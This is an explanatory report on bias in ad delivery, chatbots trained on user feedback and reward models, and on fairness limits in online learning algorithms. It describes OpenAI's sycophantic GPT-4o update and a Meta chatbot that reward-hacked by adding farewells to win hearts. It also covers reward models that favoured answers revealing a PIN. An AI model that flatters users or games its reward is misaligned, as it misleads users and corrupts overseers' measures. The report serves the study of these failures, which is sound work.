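Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, tested ad delivery in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and found similar biases around the world, according to a CNN report reposted by WebJosh. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said Facebook showed jobs for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women.

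These tests extend the evidence to more countries, but they compare different occupations. Men and women are trained as electricians or hairdressers at different rates, so unlike the audit by Imana and colleagues, the tests do not separate the effect of stereotypes from the effect of qualifications.

Bureau Clara Wichmann took the Dutch findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's European advertising, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, the legal theory behind the Workday case. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the Institute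 concluded the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women "typically female professions".

The Institute did not need to establish how the algorithm had learned this. It held that Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, and that the company must revise it. The plaintiffs suing Workday have a harder task because they bear the burden of proof. The Institute made no finding of age discrimination, although Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw certain advertisements more than others.

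Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor says the company acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses information including age, location, interests and gender to decide who sees an advertisement. If Bannor is right, Facebook's Dutch users did not have the protection that Meta had promised Americans and Canadians two years earlier.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog found that the system discriminated indirectly and "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job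 ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to correct the problem.

Meta rejected the decision in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The three months ended in early 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's interview, published that October, covers both decisions but does not mention any later court ruling on either or any change Meta made in response.

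## Chatbots that learn from conversations and ratings

Users' reactions can change what a chatbot writes, whereas an advertising system chooses among advertisements that people have already made. Companies have published good evidence that ratings can make a chatbot more flattering or more cheerful. The evidence about protected groups is weaker, because it comes mostly from laboratory tests of models that did not learn from a live service.

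### Four ways users can change a chatbot

A chatbot with a memory stores notes from a person's earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input when that person returns. The notes don't change the model, so they affect only that person.

The other routes can change the chatbot for everyone. Developers can retrain it on selected conversations, which makes it more likely to write similar replies. They can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers users' prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

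| Route | What changes | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stored notes about one user | That user |
| Retraining on conversations | The chatbot's model | Everyone who uses the new version |
| Reward model fitted to votes | The scores that guide training | Everyone, once developers use the scores |
| Reinforcement learning on live use | The chatbot's model | Everyone who uses the new version |

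Developers often make these changes in batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team collected recent conversations, trained a new version and compared it with the old one on randomly chosen users for a week. It built 15 versions, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

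One step combined several of the routes. The team generated several answers to each prompt from real users, kept the answer with the highest reward score if it passed a threshold, and trained the next version on the answers it kept. In one test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's users produced 10.6 percent more engagement per active user than training on older prompts.

### Tay and Lee Luda

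Two older chatbots often appear together as examples of machines that picked up abuse from the public, but the abuse came from different places.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating what users said and then generating racially charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as BBC's *Tay* reports. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tay (chatbot)*.

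The abuse therefore came from live users making a deliberate attack, not from the everyday habits of a large public. Tay could repeat users' words without learning anything, so the repeated posts do not show that its model had changed. The posts it composed itself are better evidence of a change, although a chatbot can also pick up a style from the current conversation without any change to its model.

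The South Korean start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist language, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. ScatterLab apologised for the chatbot's discriminatory remarks about minorities and suspended the service in January 2021, according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*.

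ScatterLab said Lee Luda had learned this language from its original training data, not from the people who talked to it. That data came from private messages that people had submitted to the company's other apps, one of which estimated whether someone had romantic feelings for the user. South Korea's privacy regulator found that ScatterLab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The regulator fined the company for privacy violations, not for the chatbot's prejudice. Lee Luda also produced real people's names and home addresses, which fits ScatterLab's explanation, since the old messages contained such details. Like Amazon's résumé tool, Lee Luda learned its bias once, from old records.

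### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.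 In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Memory may have made the flattery worse for some people, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and missed the problem before launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the new version because a small trial suggested that users liked it. The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of votes that had helped to train the model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

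In this episode, live feedback shifted a model's behaviour for a very large number of users, but OpenAI changed too many things at once to measure how much the votes contributed. OpenAI's account describes flattery of users in general and does not compare how the model treated different groups, so the episode does not show demographic bias.

### What happens when a chatbot trains on hearts

A Meta experiment gives cleaner evidence of how ratings affect a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the "Love" reactions that people can add to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted Love reactions. All three also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The team randomly assigned real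 users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts come from the live trial, and the helpfulness scores come from a reward model based on expert judgements. Even the 28 percent gain was small in absolute terms, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 answers to about 13.

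The chatbot became more cheerful and also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average answer. The most strongly trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, repeating its farewell when a user typed gibberish. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means a model raises its score without giving people what the score was supposed to measure. The heart model also sometimes gave lower scores to refusals of unsafe requests, since users seldom reward a refusal, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

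Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up votes on Meta's AI characters. Users often upvoted the final answer but not the useful clarifying question before it, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers over questions. They also tended to vote at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team therefore took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers, and used predicted votes only to help select training examples.

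A chatbot can pick up a feature of its training conversations even when the reward model doesn't score that feature. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. A chatbot could pick up a dialect or a stereotype in a similar way, but they did not test that.

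### Who supplies the ratings

Few people rate answers, and those who do are not a random sample. Han and colleagues report that only about one in 1,000 Meta AI messages received a heart, mostly in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People who use the chatbot for companionship therefore probably have more influence on a model trained on hearts than people who use it for schoolwork.

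Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that this sample differs from ordinary use and that the kinds of people who give ratings may have changed over the period. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may give ratings to complain about them, so a larger share of ratings would come from people discussing personal problems.

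Ratings can also be a poor guide to the raters' own interests. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-up votes was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The votes applied to whole conversations, so it is unclear which answers users liked.

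Developers can adjust the mix of conversations before training. Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of the conversations at 3 percent and balanced the sample by region and language. The cap stops a popular character from dominating, but neither step ensures that men and women, or older and younger people, have equal influence. None of these three studies reports the sex, race or age of the people who gave the ratings.

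### One reward model for two groups

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways, X and Y, and users make 1,000 choices between them. Group A makes 800 of the choices and always picks X, while Group B makes the other 200 and always picks Y.

A common type of reward model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score, r, and predicts

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) ÷ (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

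To fit the data, this probability must be 0.8, so X must score about 1.39 points (the natural logarithm of 4) more than Y. The model's input does not identify who is asking, so both groups get the same scores. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on separate answers would also rank X above Y, with 80 percent approval for X and 20 percent for Y.

A product that picks the higher-scoring answer will serve X to everyone. Reinforcement learning often moves less abruptly, because developers penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting version. If it starts out equally likely to give either answer, the standard penalty leads to

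odds of X against Y = 4^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot gives X 80 percent of the time. When β is 0.5, the figure is 94 percent, and when β is 0.1, the chatbot almost never gives Y.

| | Group A gets its preferred answer | Group B gets its preferred answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 68% |
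| Always X | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The overall column assumes that each group's share of chatbot use equals its share of the ratings. A user trial that counted only total approval would show a rise from 50 to 80 percent, even though group B never gets the answer it wants. Once the chatbot stops giving Y, the service also stops collecting ratings for it.

If participation is skewed, group A could supply 80 percent of the ratings while making up only 40 percent of users. Serving X to everyone would then disappoint the other 60 percent of users.

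Whether this is unfair depends on the question. If Y is factually wrong, group B is better off with X. But if X and Y are two reasonable styles of advice, or two views on a contested moral question, a single score ranks one above the other when the groups only differ in taste. A chatbot could use its memory to give each person the answer they prefer, provided it learned that person's own preferences instead of guessing them from gender, as the Chinese job boards did.

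### Reward models that favour some views and dialects

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that seven openly available reward models matched the opinions of some demographic groups better than others. The study gave the models 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's views.

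Dialect can also affect the scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The models picked the better answer an average of 4 percentage points less often in the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but to an answer that revealed the PIN when the same exchange was in African American Language.

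All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to steer the conversation away from the user's dialect. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect.

The size of the bias is uncertain because the translations may read awkwardly. In earlier tests, speakers of the dialect rated the output of one of the two translation methods about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models scored the African American version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts had no prompts, so scoring them was an unusual task for a reward model.

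A newer test, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found a mixed pattern. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and their direction varied by subject. Algorithm problems tended to score higher in mainstream English, and logic and planning problems in African American English. These results are hard to reconcile with a uniform penalty for African American English, but they show that wording can change a score even when the meaning stays the same.

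Developers typically train reward models on fixed collections of annotators' judgements. The biases in these three studies should therefore be grouped with those learned from old records, unless a company keeps retraining its reward model on new votes. No study has traced a demographic bias in a deployed chatbot to live user feedback.

In the closest case, Nie and colleagues at Meta found that their chatbot sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Their reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts, so they collected extra comparisons to correct it. These comparisons and new training examples cut the failure rate on a set of difficult prompts from 75 to 1.5 percent. But they do not say how the bias arose, and their main reward model learned from annotators, not from users' votes.

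Han and colleagues' experiment suggests how a company could settle the question. It could train versions of a chatbot that differ only in the weight they give to users' ratings, then compare how well each serves people of different ages, races and dialects.

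## Writing a fairness limit into an online learning objective

A chatbot that learns one score for all its users will favour the group that supplies most of the ratings, because nothing in its objective discourages this. One remedy is to write a fairness limit into the objective, so that the system must stay within the limit while maximising clicks, repaid loans or good ratings. Theorists have worked out how to do this and roughly how much it reduces performance. The answers depend heavily on the measure of fairness and on which outcomes the system observes.

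### Regret under a limit

Regret, as in the bandit problem, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule. Suppose a service makes one decision in each of T rounds, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Nobody can identify the best fixed rule until all the outcomes are in, so a learner can't be expected to match it from the start. Theorists instead require regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round approaches that of the best rule. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) note in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* that many standard algorithms have regret of order √T. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 extra mistakes, ignoring constants, or one per 1,000 decisions.

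Once the objective includes a fairness limit, regret is measured against the best fixed rule that meets that limit, so it doesn't include the accuracy lost by meeting it. If the most accurate rule makes 10 errors per 100 decisions and the most accurate fair rule makes 12, a learner with zero regret still makes 12.

### In every round or on average

Take the gap to be the difference between two groups' selection rates, and suppose the service will tolerate a gap of 0.05. It can impose this in two ways:

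minimise total loss, with gap ≤ 0.05 in every round

minimise total loss, with average gap ≤ 0.05 over all rounds

If the gap is 0.12 on Monday, 0.01 on Tuesday and 0.02 on Wednesday, the average is 0.05, so the service has met the averaged limit even though it broke the daily one on Monday.

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses two matching measures of failure. Total violation is the sum of gap − 0.05 over all rounds, so the slack on the other days cancels Monday's excess of 0.07 and the total is zero. Hard violation adds up only the excess from rounds that exceed the limit, which gives 0.07.

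Measuring hard violation comes closer to what most people would mean by fairness here, because a woman who missed a job advertisement on Monday isn't helped by better figures on Wednesday. But a limit on every round is hard to apply to small batches. If a batch of 100 people includes only 10 from group B, selecting one more of them raises that group's selection rate by 10 percentage points, twice the tolerance. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore lets single batches exceed the limit as long as the total stays within it.

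Violations can also cancel out when a system chooses at random between several rules. A service that tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to show a job only to men or only to women would be fair on average but discriminate every day. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, avoid this by penalising each rule's violations without letting slack in other rules offset them.

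### The primal-dual method

A common way to enforce a limit is to penalize the model for breaking it and keep adjusting the weight of the penalty, written λ. Theorists call this a primal-dual method, where the model is the "primal" part and λ is the "dual" part.

In each round, the current model makes its decisions and the service records the loss and the gap. The model then moves a small step in the direction that most reduces

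loss + λ × (gap − tolerance)

Finally, the weight changes according to

new λ = old λ + step size × (gap − tolerance)

or becomes zero if this would be negative. The weight rises whenever the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose the weight λ starts at 0, the first gap is 0.12, the tolerance is 0.05 and the step size is 0.5. The new weight is 0 + 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.035. The objective now penalises the gap, so in the next round the model trades a little accuracy for a smaller gap.

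What happens later depends on how the model responds. Suppose clicks are highest at a gap of 0.12 and the loss is the squared distance from 0.12. If the model fully adapts to each new weight λ, it will choose a gap of 0.12 − λ/2.

| Round | Gap | Excess over tolerance | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.132 |
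| 20 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.140 |

The weight settles at 0.14, which is just high enough to hold the gap at the tolerance. Nobody had to know this figure in advance. Since λ rises by half of the excess each round, the total excess over all rounds must be 0.14 ÷ 0.5 = 0.28. Many of the proofs use the same reasoning to show that if the weight stays small, the total violation must be small too.

A larger step size corrects the gap faster but can overshoot. With a step size of 3, λ rises to 0.21 after one round and the gap drops to 0.015. λ then falls to 0.105 and the gap rises to 0.068, back above the tolerance. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) caps the step size to prevent such swings when the limit drifts slowly, for example because the mix of users is changing.

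Some designs use a penalty without a limit. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, define the reward as income minus a penalty for each measure of unfairness. In the example above, a penalty weight fixed at 0.035 would leave the gap at about 0.10, because accepting the penalty would give the service a higher total reward than meeting the limit. Penalties have the advantage of still working when several measures conflict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of political advertising, where a platform might have to treat parties equally in money spent, people reached and posts shared, and may be unable to do all three at once.

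### How much violation the theory allows

The best guarantees for regret and total violation are both about √T. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reviews how the violation bound improved. In 2022, Guo and colleagues achieved regret of order √T with total violation of order T^(3/4), even when the limits change arbitrarily from round to round. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze reduced the violation to order √T × log T. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on average violation from 0.032 to 0.014 per round.

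These results compare the learner with a rule that would have respected the limit in every round. A rule that only has to respect the limits in total, over all rounds, is harder to match. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the limits can change arbitrarily, no algorithm compared with such a rule can keep both its regret and its violation growing more slowly than T.

Yu and colleagues study limits that vary at random around a stable average, as the measured gap does when each day brings a new sample of the same population. Earlier methods for this case required that some rule meet the limit with room to spare, which is called Slater's condition. With spare room ε, the best known violation bound was of order √T ÷ ε. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance has an expected gap of zero, so a tolerance of 0.05 leaves spare room of 0.05 and the bound is 20√T. If the tolerance is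 0.001, the bound is 1,000√T, which is too large to guarantee anything over a million rounds. Yu and colleagues remove the condition by subtracting a correction from the weight in each round to keep the weight from growing too large. Their regret is of order √T and their violation is of order √T × log T, however little spare room there is.

*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) also finds that a similar method can enforce exact equality, but only under stronger assumptions than those needed when the constraint allows a tolerance.

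Chance limits how tight a fairness constraint can be. Even if a service selects both groups with the same probability, their totals will differ by an amount of order √T after T rounds, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. In *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, Chzhen, Giraud and Li (2023) wanted to limit the difference in average costs between groups about this tightly. Previous methods for their type of bandit problem could handle total limits no smaller than about T^(3/4). By adjusting the penalty weights in small steps, they reduced this to roughly √T.

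The bounds have two weaknesses. First, they limit only the total violation. A total of 1,000 over a million rounds averages only 0.001 per round, but it would also allow a gap of 0.12 for the first 14,000 rounds, which would affect only the people who applied early. Second, the proofs require the loss and the gap to be convex functions of the model's settings, meaning bowl-shaped, so that the learner can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* points out that demographic parity and similar measures are usually not convex when they count yes-or-no decisions. The primal-dual method is therefore still sensible for most large models, but the bounds are not guaranteed to hold.

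### When only accepted people reveal an outcome

So far the learner has seen every outcome, but a lender has selective labels: it sees repayment only for the loans it made. A fairness limit calculated from those loans can look satisfied while the lender badly violates it among all applicants. The same problem kept group B's estimate at 45 percent in the earlier hiring example.

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) requires fairness in every round and among all applicants, including those whose outcomes the lender never sees. Its main measure is a version of equal opportunity applied to mistaken approvals. Among people who would default, the lender must approve nearly the same share in each group.

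The lender's rule must be fair from the first day, when the lender knows nothing about who will default. Bechavod and colleagues therefore have the lender accept everyone at first. This approves 100 percent of future defaulters in both group A and group B, so the difference between the two rates is zero whatever the applicants are like. The opening phase also gives the lender outcomes for a representative sample.

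The lender then uses these outcomes to calculate the gap for each possible rule, including rules that choose at random between two simpler ones, and discards any rule whose gap is too large. A bandit algorithm chooses among the remaining rules for the rest of the rounds, exploring a little.

The sample is finite, so a rule that looks fair in it may be slightly unfair in reality. The lender can therefore promise only a somewhat looser limit than the one its rival must meet. The table shows the trade-off for a million applicants, ignoring constants. The lender chooses the number a, which sets the length of the opening phase.

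| a | Opening phase, and order of regret: T^(2a) | Unfairness beyond the limit: T^(−a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

If the rival's limit is 0.05 and a is 1/4, the lender can promise a gap of about 0.08. It must accept ten times as much regret to promise a gap of 0.06. The last row is impractical because the opening phase takes up all the rounds.

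The pattern comes from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of about 0.03, and 10,000 gives about 0.01. Bechavod and colleagues proved that a better algorithm cannot avoid this. They constructed two nearly identical populations and two accurate rules, one fair only in the first population and the other fair only in the second. A learner cannot tell the populations apart until it has seen enough people. Until then, it must accept or reject almost everyone to be sure of staying fair, and either choice leads to many wrong decisions.

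They call the cost mild, and it is for a large online lender, which can afford to accept 1,000 applicants out of a million without checking them. But the method assumes that applicants keep coming from the same population and that the lender can accept as many as it likes. An employer with one vacancy can't hire everyone, and a page with room for four profiles can't show a thousand, so such services have to explore with fewer people at a time.

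Fairness in the opening phase also means only that approval rates are equal. The lender makes loans to people who will default, which may hurt them as well as the lender. If one group contains more of these people, it will suffer more defaults despite the equal approval rates. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which fixed fairness constraints harmed minority groups through similar delayed effects.

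### When cases arrive in an adversarial order

Bechavod and colleagues' learner benefits from a stable population. Blum and colleagues studied a learner without one. In their version, an opponent who knows the algorithm decides which outcomes occur and when, so a guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds through recessions, changes in fashion and any other shift. The learner has the advantage of seeing every outcome, and it only has to combine rules that are each already fair by themselves.

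Even so, it cannot equalise false negative rates (the share of qualified people in each group that it wrongly rejects) while keeping its regret low. Blum and colleagues prove this using two rules, one that rejects everybody and one that is wrong slightly more than 25 percent of the time for every kind of applicant. The table shows their construction for 800 people, with rounded figures.

| Period | Group | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified people rejected |
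|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | A | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| First half | B | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | A | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| Second half | B | 200 | 200 | 50 |

In the first half, only a quarter of applicants are qualified, so rejecting everybody is wrong 25 percent of the time and narrowly beats the other rule. A learner with low regret has to reject everybody, because the second half might be the same. When three-quarters of applicants in the second half turn out to be qualified, the learner switches to the other rule. By the end, it has rejected 125 of the 200 qualified people in group A, or 62.5 percent, but only 50 of the 200 in group B, or 25 percent, because more of group A's qualified applicants applied before the switch.

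This learner ignored group membership, but a learner that uses it can also fail. Blum and colleagues proved this for settings where an opponent reacts to the learner's choices and the smaller group makes up less than 49 percent of cases. They left open whether the problem is easier when the groups are exactly the same size.

Equal false negative rates may still be attainable in practice, since real applicants do not arrive in an order designed to defeat the software. But the example needs only two periods with different proportions of qualified people, which could easily happen in a labour market. A rule that is fair in each period can then produce an unfair record over the year.

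Blum and colleagues did find that overall error rates, which count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances together, can be kept nearly equal across groups even when an adversary chooses the order of the data. Their method runs a separate learner for each group. Each learner keeps a weight for every rule and lowers it whenever the rule makes a mistake, so the learner's error rate ends up close to that of the best rule for its group. Since each rule is equally accurate for both groups, the two learners finish with nearly the same error rate.

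The method works only because its learners don't beat the best fixed rule. A learner that switches rules quickly enough to beat it might do so in one group but not the other, and the two error rates would then differ.

Equal error rates are a weak form of fairness, as Blum and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a college has applicants from two ethnic groups, and half of each group is qualified. A racist official who admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other is wrong about half of each group, so the error rates are equal. The measure makes more sense where every mistake does similar harm, as in speech recognition.

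### Treating similar people similarly

The methods above compare groups. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, apply Dwork's idea that similar people should have similar chances. Their learner sees a person's features, chooses between two options, such as interviewing or not, and observes the result of that option only. If p(x) is the chance of an interview for someone with features x, the rule must always satisfy

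|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where a smaller L means a stricter limit.

Suppose the only feature is a test score between 0 and 1, and interviewing is worthwhile on average for scores above 0.5. Without a limit, the best rule rejects everyone at 0.49 and interviews everyone at 0.51. With L = 2, the chances of an interview at those two scores can differ by at most 4 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly and the average benefit of an interview rises steadily with the score, the best fair rule raises the chance steadily from zero at a score of 0.25 to 100 percent at 0.75, which gives 48 percent at 0.49 and 52 percent at 0.51.

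This gradual climb makes learning harder. The learner must still find the boundary where interviewing becomes worthwhile, which is all it would need to do without the limit, but it must also set the chances of an interview near that boundary. Raising them on one side requires raising them on the other, so the best choice depends on how many people are on each side. When people have several features, this balance can vary along the boundary, and the learner has to estimate it separately in each region.

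Xue and colleagues proved that regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, when there are up to three features. For d = 4 or more features, it is of order

T^((d − 2)/(d − 1))

Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 for three features, 10,000 for four, 32,000 for five and 215,000 for ten. At ten features, the average loss per round is still about 0.2 higher than the best fair rule's.

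They also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, at least when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. The proof divides the boundary into many small patches. In each patch, slightly more people may be on one side or the other, and the best fair rule depends on which side has more. With many features, there are so many patches that the learner sees too few people in each to tell.

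This is a worst case, and regret often grew more slowly in their simulations. In several settings with four features, it grew at about the rate of √T, because the best fair rule was the same all along the boundary. When they designed a population without that symmetry, regret grew as about T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

Xue and colleagues also tested the method on two real datasets. One contained 43,303 census records, from which the learner had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other contained 73,462 records of people's employment status. Tightening the limit from L = 4 to L = 0.25 lowered accuracy over 32,768 rounds from 76.8 to 74.3 percent on the census data and from 57.5 to 54.0 percent on the employment data, a modest loss for a much stricter rule. However, they first compressed the records' 11 or 12 features into three, too few for the steep rise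 in regret to have begun.

The compression also affected which people counted as similar. This kind of limit needs no information about race or sex, but it depends entirely on the distance measure someone chooses.

### Meeting a limit with prejudiced labels

The main objection to all these methods is that an unfair rule can meet a limit calculated from flawed data. In the interview example at the start, recruiters had overlooked half of group B's 60 qualified people, so a rule with a true gap of 40 percentage points appeared to satisfy equal opportunity.

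The primal-dual method measures a gap of zero for that rule, so the penalty weight stays at zero. If the method could measure the true gap of 0.40, the first update would raise the weight by 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.175. More data won't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The regret bounds don't help either, since they compare the learner with the rule that best fits the same prejudiced labels.

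The guarantees are correct, but they cover a narrower problem than the one people care about. Bechavod and colleagues state that they address models that predict better for some populations than for others, and data that is missing because the system chose whom to accept. They do not list prejudice in the recorded outcomes.

The objection is strongest when the label is somebody's opinion, such as a click, a rating or a recruiter's decision. It is weaker for loan repayment, which does not depend on whether a loan officer liked the borrower, although the outcome loop described earlier can still distort it.

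One reply is to use demographic parity, which ignores the labels. In the interview example, the parity gap is 0.24, so the first update raises the weight by 0.095. This would push the model in the right direction if group B really had 60 qualified people, but if it had only 30, the service would end up interviewing less suitable people. The labels cannot show which number is correct, so choosing parity requires a judgement about the cause of the gap.

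Another reply is to calculate the loss and the limit from different data. Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm already allows this, because it takes its fairness limit from the opening phase and its loss from later rounds. A hiring service could ask trained reviewers to judge a few thousand anonymised applications, then use their judgements to measure the gap while still calculating the loss from recruiters' clicks. This reply seems more promising, but it helps only to the extent that the reviewers are less prejudiced than the recruiters.

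*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the related problem of people whose outcomes are missing. It fills in the missing outcomes with predictions and then limits how wrong they can be. For some measures, the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the gap calculated with these predictions is at most ω/2 and

(rejection rate × error bound), added up over the groups, ≤ ω/2

Suppose ω is 0.10. A lender rejects 60 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, and its predictions for rejected people could be off by 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. The sum is (0.60 × 0.02) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.052, which is slightly too high. The lender can improve its predictions for group B, or reject only 70 percent of that group, which lowers the sum to 0.047. Either way, it must sometimes lend to people similar to those it rejects, or it will have no basis for its predictions. This approach handles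 missing outcomes well, but it treats the outcomes the lender does see as true, so it would not detect a prejudiced rating.

### The need for group data

Any limit on a gap between groups needs group data. Blum and colleagues show how badly a learner can go wrong without it, using an example with two rules and four periods. In the first period, group A arrives and rule 1 is always right. In the second, group B arrives and rule 2 is always right. In the third, group A returns and rule 2 is still right. In the fourth, group B returns and rule 1 is right again.

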